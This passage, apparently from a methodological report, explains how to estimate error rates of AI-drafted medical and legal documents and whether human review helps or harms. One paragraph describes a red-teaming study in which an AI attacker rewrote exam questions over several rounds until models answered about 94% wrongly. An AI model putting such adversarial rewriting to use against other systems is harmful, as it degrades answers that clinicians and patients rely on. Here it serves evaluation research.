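The three terms under the square root account for sampling error in the machine-scored drafts, the specificity and the sensitivity. With 2,000 machine-scored drafts, 300 sound drafts and 100 bad ones, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and about three quarters of the variance comes from estimating the specificity. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the interval is 0.7% to 6.5%.

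That is a poor result for the effort. If the experts had instead marked 400 random drafts and found 16 bad ones, the Wilson interval would be 2.5% to 6.4%, without any machine scoring. Lee and colleagues show that a model scorer beats human scoring alone only for certain combinations of scorer accuracy and true error rate. When errors are rare, the scorer needs very high specificity, and to prove it has that, the team needs many drafts that experts have marked as sound.

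*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the scorer is weak, meaning that Se + Sp − 1 is small. If that value is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by ten points. The formula also can't recover a positive error rate when the scorer flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle transactions, a model judge flagged no defects in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

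### The correction in a medical test

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used the correction in a red-teaming study, which tries to provoke failures. They gave 15 models 131 medical prompts that had previously made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. An automated checker built from OpenAI models looked for seven kinds of error, such as outdated facts, invented references and unsafe advice.

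The researchers first tested the checker on 260 answers, about half of which contained hallucinations. Its sensitivity was 83.2%, and the published figures imply a specificity of about 80%. They then corrected each model's hallucination rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula and ran 10,000 simulations so that the intervals would include the uncertainty about the checker's accuracy.

The checker flagged an average of 62.6% of answers from nine proprietary models and 72.5% from six open ones, or 66.6% overall. Applying the correction to that average gives

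(0.666 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.832 + 0.80 − 1) = 74%

The main error rate that Pan and colleagues report is also 74%, which suggests that it is the corrected figure. The correction raised the rate because the checker's missed errors outnumbered its false alarms, since most answers contained errors.

The 74% isn't an estimate of p for any clinic, because the prompts were selected for having caused hallucinations. The calibration may also overstate the checker's accuracy. The sound answers used in the calibration were near-ideal, had been vetted by physicians, and came from a different collection than the hallucinated ones. Ordinary answers are probably harder to classify, and if the checker's specificity on them is below 80%, the true rate is below 74%.

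### Combine expert and machine scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer another way to use a cheap but imperfect scorer. Experts mark a small random sample of drafts, the machine scores those and a much larger set, and the experts' results correct the machine's average. In its simplest form, the estimate is

machine's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − machine's rate) on the small set

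Suppose the machine flags 6% of 2,000 drafts. In a separate random sample of 400, experts find 16 bad drafts (4%) and the machine flags 26 (6.5%), 13 of them correctly. The estimated share of bad drafts is 6% + (4% − 6.5%) = 3.5%. This is lower than the experts' 4% because the small sample seems to have contained a slightly higher share of suspicious drafts than the larger set.

With a mediocre scorer, this can be less precise than ignoring the machine. The standard error here is 1.1 percentage points, against 0.98 for the experts' 400 scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by giving the machine a weight, λ:

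experts' rate + λ × (machine's rate on the large set − machine's rate on the small set)

With a λ of 0, the estimate uses only the experts' scores, and a λ of 1 gives the simple version. The team can calculate the best value from its own data. In the example it is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 4% + 0.4 × (6% − 6.5%) = 3.8%, with a standard error of 0.81 points. To be as precise without the machine's scores, the experts would have to score about 590 drafts, about 190 more than they did. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a well-chosen λ makes the result at least as precise as the experts' scores alone.

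The choice between the two methods depends on which drafts the experts have marked. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the drafts whose error rate the team wants to know. Rogan-Gladen also works with a calibration set that has extra bad drafts added, as long as the scorer is as accurate on that set as on the real drafts. That condition fails if the calibration set contains mostly hallucinations and the real drafts mostly omissions, which model scorers often miss. For most clinics and firms, a random sample marked by experts is the better choice, because it gives a usable estimate even if the scorer is poor. Both methods assume the experts' marks are correct, so the estimate leaves out errors the experts overlook.

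### What no interval covers

All these intervals apply only to requests like those in the bank. If 5% of real requests are of a kind the team never tested, and the measured error rate on the rest is 1%, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%, because the model could get all or none of the untested requests right. Adding more questions of the kinds already in the bank won't narrow that range.

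Pan and colleagues tested how well good scores hold up when questions are altered. They took exam questions that each model had answered correctly and let an AI attacker change them in up to five rounds, for instance by adding distracting details or reversing the question. The models then got about 94% of them wrong. Real patients don't set out to mislead a model, so this result doesn't predict the error rate in a clinic, but an interval around the original exam score would not have shown the weakness. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST's draft guidance on testing, researchers who ran 14 leading models through more than 500 tests also cite growing reports of a gap between test scores and results in use.

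The interval also applies only to the version of the system the team tested. A new prompt or model can raise the error rate, as it did in the tests of clinical notes and court filings. The team should record the model version, prompt, settings and date with each estimate. The contract should require the supplier to announce model changes, and the team should run the bank again after each one.

A team that tests a new version of the model should compare it with the old one question by question, as Miller recommends, because both versions face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose the old version failed 3 of 300 questions and the new one fails 9, with 2 failures in common. The versions then differ on 8 questions, and the new one is worse on 7 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time by chance. A threefold rise in errors on 300 questions could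 therefore be due to chance, and a team that sees one should test more questions before it relies on the old estimate to release drafts from the new version.

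## Measure what reviewers catch, miss and make worse

An organisation can estimate p from a question bank, but it can measure the catch rate, d, and the damage rate, b, only by testing its reviewers. It needs both rates to find the point at which review starts to add more errors than it removes. In two experiments with language models, physicians caught about a third of the errors they were shown.

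### Plant known errors among real drafts

Ordinary work doesn't reveal the catch rate, because nobody knows how many drafts were wrong. If reviewers corrected 30 bad drafts last month, they caught 75% of the total if there were 40 and 10% if there were 300. The team therefore needs drafts whose errors it already knows:

1. Collect drafts from past requests that experts have checked and found sound.
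2. Put one consequential error into some of them and leave the rest alone.
3. Mix them into the reviewers' work without saying which are which.
4. Save each text before and after the review.
5. Ask scorers whether the planted errors are gone, and whether any of the sound drafts now contains a consequential error.

The share of altered drafts that the reviewers put right is d, and the share of sound drafts that they spoiled is b.

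The planted errors should resemble the ones the model made on the question bank. A team that plants only wrong doses won't learn whether reviewers catch omissions, so it should also delete sentences from some drafts. Software can mark every passage the reviewer changed, so that scorers read only those when checking whether the reviewer made the draft worse. They should check deletions as closely as new text, because a reviewer who shortens a reply may cut a warning.

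PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed drafts answering 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, which suggests that asking reviewers is a poor way to measure safety.

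A hospital also can't tell how often its staff catch mistakes by counting how often they edit drafts. Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without editing them, or seven to nine of every 20. At least 13 physicians missed each error, so at least four of them must have edited the draft and left the error in.

A useful test needs more drafts than this. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for d runs from 31% to 50%. The damage rate needs a larger sample because damage is rarer. If reviewers spoil 3 of 300 drafts, the interval for b runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Results from drafts reviewed by the same person are also not independent, so the team has to widen both intervals, as it would for related questions in a question bank.

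### Keep the test away from real patients and cases

A planted error must never reach a patient or a court. It is safest to test with invented patients or closed cases in a copy of the reviewing software that can't send anything. Reviewers may behave differently in a copy, though, so some teams will prefer the live queue. There, the software has to hold back every test draft after approval, and someone has to confirm that it does before the test starts. A test draft should never replace a reply that a real patient is waiting for, and it should stay out of medical records. A law firm shouldn't bill a client for time spent on the test, or keep an altered brief in the folder of a live case, where a colleague could file it by mistake.

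Testing reviewers this way also deceives them, at least a little. A hospital can reduce the deception by telling staff that some drafts over the coming months will be tests and showing them the answers afterwards. The warning probably makes reviewers more careful, so their catch rate may fall once the tests stop.

Managers should not use the results to discipline individuals. Staff who fear for their jobs will warn each other about test drafts, which ruins the measurement. One person's results are also too uncertain to justify discipline. A reviewer who catches 7 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 18% to 57%.

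### When planted errors are too common

Planted errors usually make up a much larger share of a test than real errors do of actual work. In Biro's experiment, the share was 22%. Reviewers who find an error in every fifth draft have more reason to keep looking than reviewers who have just approved 50 sound replies in a row, so a test with many planted errors probably overstates d. It may also overstate b, since people who expect errors will change more text. Simulations can also have the opposite effect, because reviewers may take less care when their mistakes can't harm a patient.

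A busy clinic can avoid most of this distortion. If it handles 10,000 drafts a month and 2% are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of bad drafts only to about 3%. A firm that files 20 briefs a month would need about 20 years to plant 100 errors at a rate of one per 50 briefs, so it has to plant them more often and treat the resulting catch rate as optimistic. An organisation with many reviewers can measure the distortion directly by giving one randomly chosen group an error in every five drafts and another group an error in every fifty.

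### Physicians who see a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that their program, CORA, made on its own rather than planting errors. CORA answers questions about skin disease by searching clinical guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its sources, rated whether each source supported that choice, and could then change their own answer. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

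Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The published counts also allow a fuller breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
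| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA improved the physicians' answers, but if its answer counts as a draft and the physician as its reviewer, review increased the number of errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so p was 12.5%. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. They gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA had right, a damage rate of 10%. After review, 128 answers were wrong, or 17.4%.

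Physicians who had already found the right answer by themselves caught all 31 errors. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and the program's answer were both wrong, no physician reached the right answer, even with the sources on the screen. So the physicians caught errors using what they already knew, and reading the evidence did not measurably help.

These rates don't carry over directly to a clinic, because the physicians had answered first, and a reviewer who approves a draft usually hasn't. In 61 of the 67 spoiled decisions, the physician kept an earlier wrong answer. A reviewer who hasn't answered first can't make that mistake, so b is probably below 10% in ordinary approval. But that reviewer also has no earlier answer to compare with the draft, which could lower d. The questions also came from exams, and the researchers kept only those for which CORA classified the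 evidence it had found as sufficient.

Apparent support from a source made the physicians much more likely to trust CORA, whether or not CORA was right. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 17 of 50 if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

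The last comparison includes only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the support after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had persuaded them. An experiment that assigned good and bad sources at random would separate the two explanations.

Training in AI doesn't reliably protect physicians either. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians offered the flawed version scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. Participants were free to ignore the advice,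 but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

After statistical adjustment, the difference over all six cases was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, found that those who also saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

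Automation bias predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 AI suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience reduced the effect of a wrong suggestion, but a large drop in accuracy remained. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

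### How doctors edit a draft

A diagnosis is right or wrong, but the quality of a message to a patient is largely a matter of degree. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, or telling the model how to revise its draft.

The surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts directly. They corrected some clear errors. For example, the model had written that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and one surgeon changed this to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. But they often left advice they disagreed with if it was "not completely wrong". One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that allowed it after one week.

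Whether that counts as a miss depends on the definition of a consequential error. The surgeon missed one if an extra week prevents infections, but if both periods are acceptable, the draft needed no edit. A team that plants errors has to settle such cases before the test, or its scorers will disagree about the catch rate.

Across both editing methods, the surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections. Most deletions removed repetition, but a reviewer who cuts that much text has many chances to remove something important. When the surgeons instructed the model to revise a draft, it sometimes introduced new errors, so the reviewer has to read the whole draft again after each revision.

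Other surgeons rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They preferred both kinds of edited draft to answers written from scratch, and judged 14 of those answers harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. These ratings favour drafting with AI but don't show that editing helped, because nobody rated the original drafts. The surgeons had left three quarters of the drafts in the directly edited group unchanged, so the raters were mostly comparing the model's prose with short notes by busy surgeons.

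### Whether the clinician or the model goes first

If physicians catch errors mainly when they already know the answer, it seems sensible to have them work out their own answer before they see the draft. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this order against the reverse with 70 US physicians and written cases. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other saw them after. In both groups, the model then compared its answers with the physician's and pointed out disagreements.

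The physicians who saw the model's answer before giving their own scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. That 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Physicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the model alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

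This is evidence against always making the reviewer answer first, but only where the model is usually right. Deferring to a model that scores 87% works well on average. Answering first is meant to help in the minority of cases where the model is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test those. Even in the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physicians saw the model's answer, and rose in 52.

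The trial also exposed a flaw in the second group's workflow. Physicians entered their own diagnoses before the model gave its supposedly independent opinion. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. The model was probably repeating the physician's diagnoses. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should run the model before the physician enters anything, even if the physician doesn't see the result until later.

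### Test lawyers on copies of real briefs

None of these experiments involved lawyers. Merali, whose trial appears below, cites a 2024 experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz that found productivity gains from AI in legal analysis. A firm can't derive its catch rate from those gains, but it can measure the rate more easily than a hospital can, because a scorer can settle most disputes by opening the cited decision.

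A firm could take briefs from closed cases, verify their citations, and plant one of four errors in a copy of each: a decision that doesn't exist, a changed quotation, a real decision cited for something it didn't hold, or a precedent that a higher court has since reversed. Reporting the four catch rates separately would help show which checks reviewers perform. For example, a reviewer who looks up every case name but doesn't read the decisions will catch nearly all the invented decisions but almost none of the misused ones.

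The firm should run the test on the whole chain of drafter, citation checker and signing partner, and on each person separately, to find out how much protection each person adds.

### When review does more harm than good

Without review, the released error rate is simply p. With review, it is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)b. Review therefore lowers the error rate if

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)b < p

Subtracting p(1 − d) from both sides leaves

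(1 − p)b < pd

The left side is the share of all drafts that the reviewer spoils, and the right side is the share that the reviewer repairs. Adding pb to both sides gives b < p(b + d), so the break-even point is

p = b/(b + d)

With b = 1% and d = 40%, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4%. At that rate, 244 of 10,000 drafts would be bad, and the reviewer would repair 98 of them and spoil 98 of the good ones. If the model improves until only 1% of drafts are bad, the reviewer repairs 40 and spoils 99, and the number of bad documents rises from 100 to 159.

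The break-even point varies widely with the reviewers:

| Damage rate (b) | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 40% | Catch rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

For the physicians who used CORA, it would be 23.6%. CORA's actual error rate was only 12.5%, so their review made the answers worse.

An organisation will usually be less sure of the damage rate, b, than of the catch rate, d. Suppose it has measured a catch rate of 40 in 100 and a damage rate of 3 in 300. Varying d across its interval moves the break-even point between 2.0% and 3.1%, while varying b across its interval moves it between 0.8% and 6.8%. To find out whether review is worthwhile, a team should therefore spend most of its testing effort on sound drafts rather than on drafts with planted errors.

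The formula treats all consequential errors as equally harmful. If the errors that reviewers introduce are on average half as harmful as the ones they remove, the team can halve b, and the break-even point in the example falls to 1.2%. This could easily happen in a clinic where physicians catch missed emergencies and introduce slightly wrong waiting times. To find out, the scorers have to grade the severity of both kinds of error.

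The values of b and d also change as the model improves. Reviewers who rarely find an error may pay less attention, which lowers d, and may also edit less, which lowers b. These changes move the break-even point in opposite directions, so the team has to repeat the test when p changes substantially.

It can also try to reduce b directly, for example by requiring reviewers to name a source for every change to a dose, a date or a statement of law, and having a second person check only those changes. Cutting the damage rate from 1% to 0.1% in the example lowers the break-even point from 2.4% to 0.2%, far more than doubling the catch rate would.

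### Better models with the same final quality

Under this formula, a better model can't bring the released error rate below b, the rate it approaches as p approaches zero. A reviewer who spoils 1% of sound drafts will release about 1% bad documents even if the model makes no errors.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The participants did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts with suppliers. Merali randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or none, and experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale. Having a model raised the average grade by 0.6 points. The average stayed near 4.35 whichever model people used, although the strongest models scored above 6 when they did the tasks alone.

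Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work meets a fixed standard of their own. The payments may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. The trial is indirect evidence about review, because participants used the model as a helper instead of approving a finished draft, and graders judged overall quality instead of counting dangerous errors. The test of guardrailed AMIE is closer to review because physicians edited finished drafts. Their edits lowered the rated quality of the diagnosis more often than they raised it.

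### The case for AI alone

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used such findings to argue against supervision. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA, they contend that language models already match or beat physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, having a person correct it will probably make the results worse.

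epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved the result when the people were better than the model, and worsened it when the model was better. The argument also relies on a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Emanuel and colleagues add that experts tend to distrust algorithms, which would raise b, and that regular use of AI erodes physicians' own skills, which would lower d. On skills, Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies in which physicians working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards.

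Emanuel and colleagues exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Radiology also has the strongest evidence for combining AI and physicians. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

Everett and colleagues used the same written cases as Goh's trial, but gave physicians a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The physicians scored within two to five points of the model alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from how physicians used the model, which a better design can change. But the physicians still did not beat the model, which they would have to do for supervision to improve its answers.

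The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Other critics question the evidence, nearly all of which comes from written cases and simulated patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that doing better at a measurable step of care doesn't always help the patient. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't contradict the claim about AI alone, but it shows why a high score on a simulated case is not enough to show that patients benefit.

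Robert Wachter, a physician and author of a book on AI in healthcare, accepts that a model given curated facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may hinder it. He doubts that the model will get those facts, because patients don't know which details matter. His evidence is the study by Bean and colleagues, in which models did much worse when ordinary people described the symptoms. Wachter published a reply from Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler on his own site, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They point out that the people in the study were acting out someone else's illness, and argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so.

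The objection has some merit. When AMIE interviewed real patients in Boston, its list of possible diagnoses usually included the final one. But AMIE was designed to ask questions. A model that drafts a reply to a single message can't ask anything first, so both it and its reviewer are more likely to lack relevant facts.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits. An AI system questioned the patients and recommended treatment, and physicians who could see its recommendations made worse ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study because the visits covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The system gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. If this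 is the same study, it supports letting AI handle the cases where its confidence is high, while somebody else sees the remaining fifth.

The JAMA article has four authors, two of whom have a financial interest in the outcome. One runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to check how they chose their evidence. The article dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the 92% score it relies on came from GPT-4, also an old model. Physicians have a stake too, since their income and standing depend on the work in question.

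A clinic can find out whether its own reviewers improve the drafts they receive now, though it can't settle the article's prediction that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. It needs to keep the unedited version of each reply in a random sample and have scorers mark both versions without knowing which is which, using everything later learned about the patient. If the edited replies contain more consequential errors than the drafts, the clinic has passed the break-even point for that kind of message, whatever the average result in simulated cases.

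## Work out the time and cost of reviewing every output

Even when reviewers remove more errors than they add, the review can take as much time as the AI draft saved. In three of the four hospital pilots described below, clinicians answered patients' messages no faster with drafts than without them. Clinicians do save time on visit notes, even after editing the draft. Lawyers estimate that they save hours every week, but measurements of the time they spend checking AI-generated citations are hard to find.

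### What takes a reviewer's time

A budget for review has to cover more than reading:

- **Reading.** The reviewer reads the request as well as the draft, and often earlier messages too.
- **Looking things up.** Seventeen clinicians at a large academic health system spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit looking through the patient's record, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. With AI summaries, they spent 3 minutes 4 seconds. A reply to a message usually needs a shorter search, but a reviewer with 90 seconds per draft can't do one of that length.
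- **Editing.** In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted visit note.
- **Switching between tasks.** A reviewer who moves from one patient or case to the next has to recall or reread the facts. Published timings tend to leave this out. The Groningen team, for example, excluded the slowest 4% of reading times and the slowest 4% of writing times as probable interruptions.
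- **Waiting.** A 90-second review that starts four hours after the model finishes the draft delays the patient or client by four hours.

### Replies to patients' messages

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used the record system's logs to time the physicians in Groningen. The figures are medians in seconds, so the first two columns don't add up to the third:

| How the physician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
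|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, with at least a tenth of the wording kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, with less than a tenth kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |

When the draft was usable, physicians' median writing time was 14 seconds shorter, but they took 19 seconds longer to start, presumably because they were reading the draft. The median total time was 4 seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians discarded most of the draft in 302 of the 529 replies that began with one, and those replies took 14 seconds longer than replies begun from blank. If the medians were averages, the 227 usable drafts would have saved 15 minutes in total and the 302 discarded ones would have added 70. This is only a rough guide, since physicians chose when to use the draft and may have chosen it for different kinds of message.

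Replies based on usable drafts were also longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34. So the physicians produced more text in the same time, which is a gain only if patients need the extra words.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, examines a New York pilot in which 75 healthcare workers had access to AI-drafted replies to patients over ten months. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a saving of about 7%. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw, and 80% of the messages for which the software wrote a draft never got a reply.

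For every 1,000 drafts, staff would save 24 seconds on each of the 194 they used, or 78 minutes in all. If they spent six seconds glancing at each of the other 806, they would lose about 81 minutes. A hospital can avoid much of this loss by drafting replies only to messages likely to need one, as the New York researchers suggest.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 US studies, of which only seven took place in working record systems. In the pilots that reported usage, staff used no more than 20% of the drafts on average. Groningen's much higher rate of 58% includes replies in which physicians then discarded most of the draft.

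Two of the pilots in the review timed staff with and without drafts, and neither found a significant change in reply time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* compared 52 physicians at UC San Diego who received drafts with 70 who did not. Access to drafts was associated with longer reading times and longer replies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found no change in reading or writing times, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. A hospital can reasonably pay for that benefit, but it can't schedule fewer staff because of it.

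The seven live studies all used GPT-4, and drafts from newer models should need less editing if they are better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages without telling them which system had written each one. On a four-point scale of editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.4, while drafts from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.5 and 1.4. These ratings are impressions, and nobody timed the editing, so a hospital with a current model still has to time it.

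### What a 25% reduction in editing means

In their study, Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth write that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. That percentage doesn't compare editing a draft with writing a reply from scratch, and Dartmouth's news article includes a warning that physicians may spend longer editing than they would have spent writing. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reported both the percentage and the warning.

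The researchers compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message. A language model trained for the task looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. A sentence with no match counts as an addition that the clinician would have to make, and draft text with no match counts as a deletion. *Precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and *recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The measure of editing load, called edit-F1, combines the two:

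2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what clinicians' replies usually cover, had a precision of 20%, a recall of 43% and an edit-F1 of 0.26. A draft of 20 sentences that shares 4 with a clinician's reply of 10 would score about the same. The clinician would have to delete 16 sentences and write 6 to turn this draft into the reply, or 22 edits in total. That is 27% fewer than the 30 edits needed to delete the whole draft and write the whole reply. But a clinician starting with a blank page would have to write only 10 sentences.

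The draft therefore spares the clinician from writing 4 sentences but adds 16 to read and delete. It saves time only if reading and deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter as long as writing one. In general, the threshold is

precision ÷ (1 − precision)

At 50% precision, half the sentences in a draft are worth keeping, so the draft saves time only if deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one. Shorter drafts with less irrelevant material would therefore help more than longer drafts that cover everything. This calculation overstates the saving because it leaves out the time needed to check the sentences the reviewer keeps.

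No clinician edited a draft in this study, so it doesn't show whether editing a draft is faster than writing a message from scratch. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it, and that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30%. Burdick's colleagues say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The team plans to measure editing time.

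The result is also less firm than the number of conversations suggests. The researchers collected about 146,000 conversations but used 144,000 of them to train models. The 25% to 26% figure comes from a test on 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real messages, small models trained on past replies scored only 0.14.

A low score doesn't always mean a draft is bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24, slightly below that of the best model. Clinicians disagree about what to include, so a draft that suits one will need heavy editing by the next. A hospital could reduce the editing by adapting drafts to each clinician, or by asking its clinicians to agree on standard replies to common questions.

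### Checking the citations in a brief

Among legal professionals who use generative AI themselves, 38% say it saves them one to five hours a week and another 23% say it saves more, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). It isn't clear whether they subtracted the time they spent checking its output. Bloomberg Law found that efficiency gains lag behind AI use.

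A commentator in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers in Pompeii* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who uses AI to cut research from 6 hours to 30 minutes, then spends 10 hours checking and correcting the citations. Checking can use up the time saved because the lawyer still has to read the decisions cited in the AI draft. In ordinary research, the lawyer reads the decisions while finding them, which completes most of the check.

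How long a check takes depends on which errors it has to find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database search can reveal a case that doesn't exist or a citation that belongs to another case. To find a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misdescribed holding, the checker needs the decision itself. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's March 2026 remark that lawyers can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check the citations.

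Suppose it takes 2 minutes to confirm that a case exists and 10 minutes to read enough of it to confirm what it held. For a brief with 30 citations, the quick check takes 1 hour and the full check takes 5 hours. At $349 an hour, a lawyer's rate that *Parthenon Law* (2026) takes from the legal software company Clio, the quick check costs $349 and the full check costs $1,745. The full check would use up nearly all of the 5.5 hours that the imaginary lawyer saved on research, and with more than 33 citations it would take more time than the lawyer saved.

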